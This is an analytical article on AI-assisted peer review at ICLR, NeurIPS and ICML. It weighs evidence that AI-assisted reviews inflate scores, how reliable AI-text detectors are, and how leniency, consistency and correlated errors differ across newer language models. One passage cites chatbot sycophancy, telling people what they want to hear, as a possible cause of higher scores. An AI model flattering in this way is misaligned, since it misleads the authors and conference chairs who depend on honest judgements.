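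The discussion could also affect the pattern across papers. The most common score changes were from 5 to 6, from 6 to 8 and from 3 to 5, and papers whose scores rose had averaged 5.2 to 5.3 before the discussion. AI-assisted reviews may therefore have been generous to fairly good papers too, until human reviewers raised their scores. Kargaran and colleagues released the pre-discussion ratings for about 96% of the 2024 reviews and 99% of the 2025 reviews, so it would be easy to repeat Sharma and colleagues' analysis with those ratings.

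### Why accepted papers are a poor test

The gap almost disappears at NeurIPS. For human-written papers, the regression gives +0.02 points in 2024 and −0.01 in 2025, and neither is distinguishable from zero. At ICML 2025 it gives +0.08 on a 1-to-5 scale, which is small but statistically significant.

NeurIPS reviewers who used AI may still have inflated their scores, even though the data show no gap. Both conferences keep rejected papers private unless the authors choose otherwise, so about 95% of the papers in these datasets are accepted ones. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the accepted papers from ICLR, the gap vanished there too (−0.05 in the regression and −0.03 in the comparison within papers). The full ICLR data contain a clear gap, so we would expect a null result among accepted papers even at a conference with inflated scores.

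Part of the reason is that the leniency mostly benefits weak papers, and few of these are accepted. Selection can also hide leniency toward the papers that are accepted. If an area chair ignored AI-assisted reviews and accepted a paper only when every human reviewer gave it at least a 6, accepted papers would have no human ratings below 6, but their AI-assisted ratings could be anything. The AI-assisted reviewers would look harsh by comparison, even if they were generous on average. No real chair is this extreme, but any tendency to rely more on human reviews biases the comparison in the same direction.

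Among ICLR's human-written papers that were not accepted, the gap must average about 0.38 points to produce 0.244 overall. This figure overstates the gap, because papers with low human ratings are less likely to be accepted.

The evidence on favouritism outside ICLR is also limited. One of the three datasets, NeurIPS 2025, has a significant excess of 0.18 points when both paper and review are AI-assisted (p = 0.031). This estimate is based on 107 such pairs, and the within-paper estimate is not significant.

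### Why the estimate is higher than 0.14

Sharma and colleagues found a gap of about 0.25 points, compared with the 0.14 that Russo Latona and colleagues found for ICLR 2024. The extra year of data doesn't explain the difference, because the regression gives 0.271 for the 2024 reviews alone, slightly more than the 0.257 for 2025.

An experiment at ICLR complicates the 2025 figure. The conference sent reviewers automatic feedback from a language model on over 20,000 reviews, and they could revise their text in response (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality*, 2025). Some may have copied the model's wording into reviews they otherwise wrote themselves. This would tend to narrow the gap for 2025, so it can't explain why the estimate is higher.

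The choice of detector is a more plausible explanation. GPTZero's "AI-assisted" group includes many reviewers who only polished their wording, whereas light proofreading hardly affects the word-counting method. If polishing doesn't change scores, a group with fewer polishers will show a larger gap. Alternatively, the word-counting method may mistake human praise for machine text. This error could even produce the larger gap on weaker papers, because an unusually kind human review of a weak paper would stand out and be labeled as AI-written, while nearly every review of a strong paper contains praise. But the error probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Russo Latona and colleagues found the largest gap at the lowest reference score with a different type of detector.

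*MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new detector, applies it to ICLR reviews, and finds almost no difference in ratings, which is harder to reconcile with either estimate. Flagged reviews ranked 0.5 percentile points higher than the others in 2024 and 0.7 points lower in 2025, whereas a gap of 0.25 rating points should appear as roughly four percentile points. The comparison doesn't hold the paper constant, but neither does the regression of Sharma and colleagues, so this can't fully explain the discrepancy.

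Li and colleagues based their main analysis on the summary at the start of each review, although they also ran the detector on full reviews. In 2025 it flagged 38.6% of ICLR summaries. If the comparison of ratings relies on these flags, the missing gap has two possible explanations. One is that many reviewers had a model summarise the paper but formed the verdict themselves, in which case leniency may depend on what the model did. The other is that the word-counting method exaggerates the effect, because summaries contain little praise and flags based on them are less likely to pick out favourable human reviews by mistake. Running one detector separately on the summaries and on the lists of strengths and weaknesses, and comparing the ratings each time, would help to tell these explanations apart.

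Detectors can disagree widely about the same reviews. On about 600 papers from ICLR 2026, Pangram Labs' EditLens labelled 24% of reviews AI-generated, while *Sem-Detect* (2026) labelled 5%. So the figures of 0.14 and 0.25 are best read as estimates for two overlapping groups of reviewers, and the gap between them is not evidence that leniency grew over time.

Li and colleagues do agree with Sharma and colleagues about the papers themselves. Papers with the most AI-like abstracts ranked 6.8 percentile points lower in 2024 and 5.6 points lower in 2025.

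### Agreement with the final decision

Sharma and colleagues also checked how often reviews agreed with the final decision, counting a review as agreeing if it gave an accepted paper more than 5 or a rejected paper 5 or less. Human reviews agreed 77.7% of the time and AI-assisted reviews 73.8%. That four-point difference is substantial because ICLR accepted about 31% of the papers in the data, so a reviewer who always recommended rejection would have agreed with roughly 69% of decisions.

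They interpret the difference to mean that human reviews have more influence on decisions. It could also follow from leniency alone, because a generous reviewer will disagree with more rejections even if the area chair gives every review the same weight. Leniency fits the details better. For papers with a held-out rating of 3, human reviews agreed with the decision 80.8% of the time and AI-assisted reviews 73.5%, but for papers with a held-out rating of 8, both agreed about 79% of the time. When AI-assisted reviews disagreed with the decision on papers with a held-out rating of 5, they had recommended accepting a paper that ICLR rejected 91.6% of the time.

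*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result on agreement, comparing AI and human review scores on the same 8,015 papers at ICLR 2026. When an accepted and a rejected paper are picked at random, the accepted one has the higher average human score about 82% of the time (counting ties as half) and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Using all the reviews together raises the 82% to 88%, so the AI reviews still seem to add some information about the decision.

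### AI-assisted metareviews

Area chairs also use AI. The word-counting method classifies up to 49% of ICLR 2025 metareviews as AI-assisted, but metareviews are often short, so the method has little text to analyze.

Sharma and colleagues modelled each paper's chance of acceptance from its average rating, the spread of its ratings, its research area, and whether its metareview was AI-assisted. At equal scores, an AI-assisted metareview was associated with a 0.214 increase in the log-odds of acceptance, or about 24% higher odds. A paper with a 50% chance of acceptance would rise to about 55%. Raising a paper's average rating by 0.064 points has the same effect in the model, which is about what a paper with four reviews gains when one of its ratings is 0.25 points too high.

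The published confidence interval, 0.204 to 0.224, is too narrow to be right. It implies a standard error of about 0.005, but an ordinary logistic regression on the 19,076 papers submitted in those two years would give a standard error of at least about 0.03 for this coefficient. An interval ten times as wide would still exclude zero, so the association is probably real.

AI may not have made the chairs more lenient. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chairs may use AI mainly for acceptances, where summarising the reviews is often enough, and write rejections themselves because these need more argument. More lenient chairs may also be more likely to use AI. And the detector may be more likely to flag metareviews that recommend acceptance because they contain more praise. In the first and third cases, the decision affects whether the metareview is labelled as AI-written, instead of AI use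 affecting the decision.

Some direct evidence suggests that the chairs were not just adopting a model's verdict. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked it to accept or reject each one. It accepted 44, all of them among the 107 that the real chairs had accepted. GPT-4o may have taken the rating scale too literally, since ICLR labels an 8 just "accept" but in practice an 8 marks a very good paper. A chair who had already made a decision and asked a model to write it up would get a different result.

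## ICLR 2026: scores rise with the amount of AI text

A scan of the ICLR 2026 reviews sorts them into several levels of AI involvement. The studies of ICLR 2024 and 2025 sort reviews only into AI-assisted and human, so they can't show whether scores rise with the amount of AI text. In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who suspected that a model had written some of his reviews, offered a bounty for an analysis. The detection company Pangram Labs did the analysis and published its results online. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

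The company used EditLens, a detector that estimates how much a model contributed to a text. It sorts reviews into five levels: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, moderately AI-edited, heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated.

### How reliable the labels are

Emi first ran EditLens on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports that it labelled 12 of more than 10,000 reviews as edited to any degree, and none as fully generated. NeurIPS (2026), which has run Pangram on submitted papers, also cites audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 80 of the 2026 reviews would be entirely human-written but given an AI label. People may have picked up some of the models' phrasing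 since 2022, but the false-positive rate would have to be many times higher to matter.

The test on the 2022 reviews covers only how well EditLens separates human text from everything else. It can't show whether EditLens distinguishes heavily edited reviews from fully generated ones, because the 2022 reviews included neither. The 21% figure depends mainly on that distinction, which looks unclear. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labelled most reviews "AI" even when a model had only expanded a person's main points. In the sample of about 600 papers where *Sem-Detect* found far fewer fully generated reviews than EditLens, it put 61% of reviews in its middle category, "LLM-refined", while EditLens put 32% in its own middle category.

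EditLens can also miss machine-written reviews. *IdeaLens* (2026) tested a version called EditLens-3B, which detected between 65% and 99% of them, depending on the dataset. If Pangram's scan detected only 65%, the true share would be about 32%. The 21% could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many reviewers left the writing to a model.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* checks the labels against authors' complaints. A search of 159,775 author comments found 58 cases in which authors complained that a specific review was AI-generated. EditLens had labelled 50 of these reviews fully AI-generated, when about 12 would match by chance. This is good evidence that the labels catch blatant cases. But Pangram published its results midway through the discussion period, so some authors may have complained because they had looked up the label.

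### A gap of about 0.3 points

Emi finds that reviews with more AI involvement give higher scores. He shows the averages in a chart, which Plagiarism Today reads as roughly 4.1 for fully human reviews and 4.4 for fully generated ones. Allowing for rounding, the gap is between 0.2 and 0.4 points. The fully generated group has over 15,000 reviews, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

ICLR changed its rating scale for 2026. Reviewers could give only even numbers from 0 to 10, where 4 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 meant marginally above it. Moving from marginally below the threshold to marginally above it therefore added two points to a rating, compared with one point (from 5 to 6) in 2024 and 2025.

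This makes it risky to compare the 0.3 with the earlier estimates. Suppose one in seven AI-assisted reviews gives a paper the rating just above the threshold when a human reviewer would have chosen the one just below. This would produce a gap of 0.14 points on the 2024 scale, which is what Russo Latona and colleagues found, but 0.29 on the 2026 scale. So the larger figure isn't evidence that reviewers who use AI became more lenient.

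Emi also reports that papers with more AI text received lower scores, and contrasts this with research in which language models prefer their own writing. The two findings don't conflict, because Emi's chart averages all reviews of these papers, and most of those reviews were not fully AI-generated. Plagiarism Today misreads the chart as showing that AI reviews grade AI papers harshly. Testing for favouritism requires separating both the reviews and the papers by AI use, as Sharma and colleagues did.

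### Did reviewers delegate their judgement?

Emi argues that if reviewers had used AI only to rephrase their own opinions, AI and human reviews would have the same average score. Since the averages differ, Emi concludes that reviewers also used it to judge the papers, and suggests that the higher scores come from sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear.

The conclusion follows only if both groups of reviewers would have given the same average score without AI. One reason they might not have is that they reviewed different sets of papers. This may not matter much, since the earlier ICLR data suggest that AI-assisted reviews were spread fairly evenly across good and bad papers, but it would be easy to check by comparing reviews of the same paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that 8,015 papers with a final decision had at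 least one fully generated review and at least one other review, which is plenty for this comparison.

Lenient or hurried reviewers may also be more likely to use AI. Many reviewers were certainly busy. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), summarising a report in Nature, gives an average load of five papers in two weeks, which the senior programme chair called "much higher than what has been done in the past". This load may be slightly exaggerated, since the conference received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about 4.2 each, and its published schedule allowed three weeks. But even 4.2 is more than the 2024 average of about three. A hurried reviewer may miss a fatal flaw and score a paper too high, whether or not a model then writes the review.

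The gradual rise in scores is a problem for Emi's explanation. If delegation were the whole cause, scores should stay flat while reviewers only polish their text, and jump once a model writes the review. Review length does follow that pattern. Plagiarism Today notes that edited reviews were about as long as human ones, however heavy the editing, and that only fully generated reviews were clearly longer. If scores were already rising among lightly edited reviews, that part of the rise may be because lenient reviewers use AI more often. It could also come from delegation, because a reviewer can ask a model for a verdict and then write the review themselves.

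Some reviewers clearly delegated their reviews to a model. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a blog post, describes one who pasted in a model's answer together with its preamble. Another complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the model could not read the figures. We can't tell from these cases how much of the 0.3 delegation explains.

The blog post also mentions earlier community analyses in which AI-generated reviews scored papers more harshly. It names none of them and gives no figures, so it offers little to weigh against Pangram's result. Those analyses may have found harsher scores because they relied on reviews that authors had complained about. The post's own example is a paper that its authors withdrew after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram labelled 100% AI-generated. Authors have little reason to report a generous review,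 so a collection of complaints would make AI reviews look harsh even if they were lenient on average.

Pangram sells AI detection, and Emi ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt it. That commercial interest is a reason for caution about the claim that reviewers delegated their judgement to AI, because the claim makes detection seem more necessary. It matters less for the score gap, which outsiders can recalculate from the published labels and ICLR's public scores.

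### How ICLR handled flagged reviews

ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide allowed language models as a general writing aid. The conference's policy required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a model and made them responsible for the result. The review form had a field for disclosure, and reviewers who hid their use risked having their own papers rejected without review.

The day after Emi's post, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to find suspicious reviews and would leave the judgement to area chairs. According to its retrospective, ICLR then ran two detectors on every review and emailed area chairs a list of those that both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false accusations but misses more AI-generated reviews.

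ICLR did not automatically remove the flagged reviews. It asked area chairs to treat the flag as one sign of low quality, much as they would a very short review, because it did not want to punish reviewers who made sound judgements but used a model to write them up. Any inflated scores therefore stayed in the averages unless a chair discounted them.

These warnings may have led chairs to give suspect reviews less weight. That would weaken the link between AI scores and decisions even if the AI scores were as good as the others, and it could help explain why *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* finds that scores from fully generated reviews predict acceptance worse than other scores do.

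The comparison was also uneven because most of the 8,015 papers had only one fully generated review. It therefore set a single AI score against an average of several others, which is less noisy. The difference is much smaller among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper from this group, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 80% of the time and the higher average AI score about 75% of the time, compared with 82% and 71% for all 8,015 papers.

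### Why ICLR reset the scores

On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Someone had already collected and circulated the details of more than 10,000 submissions. ICLR found attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers, and also found that outsiders had harassed reviewers or offered them bribes.

By then reviewers had been discussing papers with authors for over two weeks. Reports suggested that people may have known of the bug since 11 November, the day the discussion began, so pressure could have caused any change to a score. ICLR froze the discussion, restored the text and score of every review to what they had been on that day, and gave each paper a new area chair. The new chairs read the discussion and tried to infer how it would have ended.

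The reset partly helps in measuring inflation, because the 2026 ratings date from before the authors replied and so show how generous each reviewer was at first. In earlier years the public record contained only final ratings. The 2026 ratings are comparable to the pre-discussion ratings that Kargaran and colleagues saved for 2024 and 2025, but not to the final ratings from those years, which were higher. Pangram published a week into the discussion, so its averages may include a few changes that ICLR later undid.

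Studying acceptance has become harder. If a reviewer raised a 4 to a 6 after a convincing reply, the recorded score is a 4 again, but the new chair could read the exchange and may have treated the review as a 6. A study that matches papers on recorded scores, as Russo Latona and colleagues did for 2024, would pair this paper with one whose reviewer gave a 4 and was never convinced.

A study of decisions alone would also miss any effect of AI reviews on withdrawals. Generous AI reviews could have encouraged some authors to stay in before any chair decided. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions. Authors withdrew 5,042 of them, the conference rejected 779 for rule violations, and 13,763 received a decision. The conference accepted 5,355, which is 27.4% of all submissions but 38.9% of those with a decision.

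### ICLR 2027

According to Hiemstra (2026), ICLR 2027 received 60,000 submissions, about three times as many as the year before. Submissions grew even though ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, and to only one on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published data on how many ICLR 2027 reviews contain AI text or what scores those reviews give.

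ICLR's new *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* could eventually provide better evidence on delegation than any detector. It requires reviewers who use a model to write or edit any part of a review to also submit their original assessment, in their own words, and their exchanges with the model. If the original assessment is harsher than the final review, the model probably influenced the verdict. If the two agree and the scores are still higher than those of other reviewers, the reviewer was probably lenient to begin with.

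Reviewers who have AI write their whole review have no original assessment to submit, which weakens this test. They would have to invent one or ask a model for it, which ICLR treats as misrepresentation. The reviewers who comply may therefore be mostly those who used AI only to polish their reviews. Authors will not see the original assessments, so outside researchers could make the comparison only if ICLR released them.

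## Scores set by language models alone

At a conference, a person submits the rating even when a model has written the review, so the gaps measured at ICLR can't show what rating a model would give on its own. Sharma and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025, 480 human-written and 60 AI-assisted. They gave it the conference's guidelines, with no instruction to be lenient or harsh, and compared its ratings with those of the human reviewers. They avoided the newer GPT-5 because its training data quite possibly included the real reviews.

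GPT-4o rated the human-written papers 1.62 points higher than human reviewers did, and the AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher. In the real reviews, scores given with and without AI differed by only 0.24 and 0.34 points, respectively.

Nearly all of GPT-4o's ratings were between 6 and 7, regardless of the paper's quality. (ICLR's own scale has no 7, so GPT-4o may have used a plain 1-to-10 scale, or these may be averages of 6s and 8s.) A nearly constant score exceeds human scores most where human scores are lowest, which explains the extra 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers without any favouritism. Human reviewers rate these papers about a point lower than human-written ones, so GPT-4o must have rated them about a third of a point lower. Among accepted papers, which get similar human ratings whether or not AI helped to write them, GPT-4o's ratings were 0.71 points too high for human-written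 papers and 0.67 points too high for AI-assisted ones.

The size of the gap also gives a rough estimate of how many AI-assisted reviewers let a language model set the score. If each of them either kept their own rating or copied GPT-4o's, about 15% would have to copy to produce a gap of 0.24 points, given that GPT-4o's ratings are 1.62 points too high. The same 15% would produce a gap of about 0.1 points among accepted papers, where Sharma and colleagues found none. This calculation is therefore too simple, but it makes widespread copying look unlikely. Reviewers may also have lowered the language model's rating or asked it to be more critical.

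### A lenient reviewer and a harsh area chair

GPT-4o scored almost every paper above the acceptance threshold when it acted as a reviewer. But it accepted only 19.1% of papers when it took the area chair's role, compared with the 46.5% that the real chairs had accepted.

So GPT-4o's leniency can change with its role, and a conference couldn't measure it once and subtract it. GPT-4o may have taken the rating scale too literally, but it may also have judged differently as a chair because it read different material. A reviewer has to find the faults alone in a paper whose authors are making their best case, whereas a chair reads lists of faults that other people have already found.

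Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, provides some evidence that a model's scores depend on what it is shown when it assigns them. Guo had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 review 22 papers, removed the scores from its reviews, and asked it in a new session to rate each paper from the critique it had written. The model originally rated 82% of the papers on the accept side of the scale, compared with 36% when it saw only the critique and 64% when it saw both the critique and the paper. The critique listed the same faults each time, but they lowered the ratings less when the model could also see the paper.

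### How 95.8% of rejected papers passed

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rate 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. Its ratings averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. Of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected, the model rated 479 (95.8%) high enough to accept.

This figure depends on a very low threshold. Zhu and colleagues found the human score that at least 95% of accepted papers in each category exceeded. For posters, the ordinary kind of acceptance, it was 5.0. They then counted a rejected paper as acceptable if GPT-5-mini gave it at least a 5. But a 5 on ICLR's scale means slightly below the acceptance threshold, so a paper could count as acceptable even if its rating was a recommendation to reject. Many rejected papers must also have met this threshold on their human scores, since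 rejected papers averaged 4.73 in 2024.

Many scores are still inflated under a stricter threshold. GPT-5-mini gave about 180 of the 991 ICLR papers (18%) a 5 or less. Even if ICLR rejected all of these, about 320 of the 500 rejected papers (64%) must have received a 6 or an 8.

The model was also too strict with the best papers. Of the 91 that ICLR had placed in its top 5%, only 62 cleared the 6.5 threshold for that group. GPT-5-mini scored papers 2.48 points above the human average when that average was 3.5, and 0.34 points below it when it was 7.5. Sorting the papers by the same human scores used in the comparison explains part of this contrast, but is unlikely to explain a difference of two and a half points.

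These results come from a prompt meant to prevent inflation. For each possible rating, Zhu and colleagues found a reference paper that had received that rating from all its human reviewers. They told the model to give a rating only to papers better than the reference for that rating. They then repeated the test on the ICLR papers without references, and once more with an instruction to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee and assume that most submissions are mediocre or flawed.

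| Prompt for GPT-5-mini | Papers rated 3 | Papers rated 5 | Papers rated 6 | Papers rated 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reference papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% |
| Without reference papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% |
| "Most critical reviewer" | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% |

Adding reference papers to the prompt lowered the average rating from about 7.3 to 6.8, and the critical prompt lowered it to about 5.8, close to the human reviewers' average of 5.70 over the whole sample. But the critical prompt did this mostly by turning 8s into 6s. It still put 80% of papers above the acceptance threshold, compared with 82% for the prompt with references, and it compressed the scores further, giving nearly three-quarters of all papers the same score.

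### Are newer models still lenient?

On papers from ICLR 2026, some models inflated scores more than GPT-4o had. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) collected 50 submissions in the version that reviewers had read. Human reviewers gave them 4.3 on average, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and two models with downloadable weights, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, both gave 7.9. Llama 4 Scout averaged 8.00 for accepted papers and 8.03 for rejected ones.

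Yet the reviews at that conference that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated scored only about 0.3 points higher than human ones. GPT-5 was already available at the time. If reviewers had copied its ratings, and it had rated papers as it did in Fichtl and colleagues' study, the gap would have been around 2.5 points. So even when a model wrote the whole review, the reviewer probably chose the score in most cases, or used a model or prompt that gave much lower scores than GPT-5 did in that study.

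Two models from early 2026 were no longer lenient on papers from the same conference. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models reviewed 100 papers that ICLR had rejected, 100 it had accepted as posters, and 100 it had accepted as orals, the small group it selects for talks. The table gives median ratings.

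| | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Gemini gave higher scores than human reviewers did to rejected papers, posters and orals. The scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from human scores for rejected papers and posters, but were lower for orals. None of the three models rated orals significantly higher than posters, and none gave a 0 or a 10.

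Guo's November 2026 study is the most direct test of whether language models still review leniently. Guo had twenty models review 24 submissions to ICLR 2027 while the conference was still reviewing them, so no model could have known the decisions. ICLR 2027 uses a scale from 1 to 4, on which 3 and 4 favour acceptance.

| Reviewer | Papers rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
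| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |
| OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 | 0–29% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

The drop seen in the small sample of 24 papers also appeared in larger random samples. On 183 papers, Opus 4.6 rated 62% on the accept side and Opus 5.5 rated 10%, and no paper moved up. Many of the newest models are therefore harsher than human reviewers, and a conference that subtracted a fixed amount from AI scores would correct Opus 5.5's scores in the wrong direction.

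The prompt affects scores, but much less than the model version does. Guo told the models in the prompt that most submissions are not accepted and that they should neither inflate nor deflate scores. Without this sentence, Opus 5.5 rated 21% of the papers on the accept side and Opus 4.6 rated 95%. When the models were told that about 30% of papers are accepted, Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6, oddly, rose to 92%.

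How generous a model looks also depends on which papers it reviews. Opus 4.6 looks very generous in Guo's study and well calibrated in that of Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez. But when Guo tested it on ICLR 2026 papers, it accepted only 28% of those it did not flag as recognised, so the two studies agree more than they seem to. Guo's explanation is that the model places the newer papers somewhat higher and has a low threshold for giving a 3, so a modest shift moves many papers past that threshold.

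Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, found a similar spread among five language models that rated 150 other ICLR 2027 submissions from 0 to 10. Average ratings ran from 3.95 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 8.08 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Gemini 4 Argon rated 80% of papers "weak accept" or higher, compared with 33% on the accept side in Guo's study. The two studies used different forms and prompts, and Leysen and colleagues had the models do very little reasoning before answering, so it is hard to tell which of these differences made Argon's ratings so much higher.

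They mainly tested whether a paper's statement about AI use changes its rating. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference for any model. All the models gave lower average ratings to papers declared to be entirely the work of AI, which is the opposite of favouring machine-written papers, at least when only the label changes.

### Why the newer versions are harsher

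A model could become harsher by finding more faults or by penalizing the same faults more heavily. To separate these, Guo took critiques of 79 papers by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, removed the scores, and had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, rate them all. GPT-6.1 Sol put 35 to 38% of the Opus 4.6 critiques on the accept side and 1% of the Opus 5.5 critiques. Since the same model did all the rating, the difference must have come from the critiques.

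Tone explains some of the gap, which narrowed from 35 percentage points to 24 when Guo had the critiques rewritten in neutral language that kept every technical point. The rest presumably comes from the content. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. The longer lists don't seem to be padding, because GPT-6.1 Sol found support in the paper for 83% of the weaknesses from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. However, that check relies on another model, and some of the supported weaknesses may be trivial.

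This matters for human reviewers who ask a model for a list of weaknesses and then choose the rating themselves. A 2024 model may have listed too few weaknesses, so the reviewer's rating may have been too high. A reviewer who now gets a list of 27 weaknesses and treats it as damning could rate the paper too low.

### Do the scores still rank papers?

If a model added exactly two points to every paper's score, a conference that used only that model could raise its threshold and accept the same papers. Only the order of the papers would matter. The usual measure of order is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Uniform inflation doesn't change the AUC, but compression lowers it by creating ties.

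*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, by Baumann and colleagues, reports 71% for fully generated reviews and 82% for human scores at ICLR 2026. These figures are AUCs of 0.710 and 0.822. The human scores were averaged over more reviews, and human scores also have an advantage in any such test because the chairs used them to make the decisions.

Language models no longer score papers leniently, but they still use a narrow range of scores. The twenty models Guo tested gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 submissions, and a 1 or a 2 to 16 of 20 papers that had won awards at major conferences. On a small set of ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, its ratings predicted acceptance no better than guessing (AUC 0.49).

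Guo also asked the model for each paper's percentile among all submissions, and these answers were more informative than its ratings, with an AUC of 0.66. Using percentiles instead of ratings raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.72 for GPT-6 Astra and from 0.84 to 0.92 for Gemini 4 Argon. Fichtl and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5's scores were informative despite being inflated, with a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score.

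Guo also compared the models with a single human reviewer, which is fairer than comparing them with a panel. Guo correlated one human rating and each model's percentile with the average of the paper's other two human ratings. The correlation was 0.44 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.23 for the single reviewer on the same papers. Two OpenAI models had a similar lead. The confidence intervals for these differences just include zero, so the models may be no better than a third reviewer, but they are very unlikely to be much worse.

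Tests on old papers can overstate the accuracy of a model that remembers them. Given only the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 and was right every time. Opus 4.6 reported recognising 11 decided papers while reviewing them and accepted all 11, when about five acceptances would have been expected. Guo has registered in advance how the models' scores will be tested against ICLR's 2027 decisions, which will be announced on 16 December 2026.

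### Repeating a review and adding reviewers

A model can also give the same paper different scores from one run to the next. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers, so the figure in the title is actually the share that did not drift. Two other OpenAI models gave identical scores for just over 30%. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

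Voss calls this a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, which seems too harsh. Two human reviewers of the same ICLR paper differ by about 1.3 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 1.15. *Style over Substance?* (2026) also repeated reviews of ten papers ten times each and found standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1.24 points depending on the model, so only the least consistent models varied as much between runs as human reviewers differ from each other. Repeatability is also a poor sign of quality when scores fall in a narrow range, since a model that gave every paper a 6 would be perfectly repeatable.

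Errors that reviewers share are more serious, because averaging doesn't remove them. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. A single model agreed with human reviewers as well as another human did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

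A standard formula shows how correlation has this effect. If $n$ reviewers have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

reviewers with independent errors. With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 8/3.1, or about 2.6. Even an unlimited number of such reviewers would be worth only 1/0.3, or 3.3.

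Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none made the models more independent while also improving the scores. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviews were more alike than human ones. Two reviewers at a real conference who both rely on a model may therefore agree because they share its mistake, and an area chair who takes their agreement as confirmation will be too confident.

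### Better comments do not mean better scores

The strongest evidence in favour of AI reviewers comes from outside machine learning conferences. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares reviews of 124 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts. The experts wrote for rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback before they submit to a journal, and authors and former journal editors had rated their reviews very highly. GPT-5.5 judged each pair of AI and human reviews in both orders, and King and Worthington report that it ranked the AI review higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, overall and on every aspect tested. Incorrect claims were also about a third as frequent in the AI reviews as in the human ones.

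A model that scores reviews might prefer machine-written prose. To test for this, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. They also checked the reviews' claims against the papers, and asked three former editors to judge ten pairs each without knowing which review was which. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that the editors preferred the AI review in the large majority of cases. Thirty judgements is a small sample, but the result agrees with the others.

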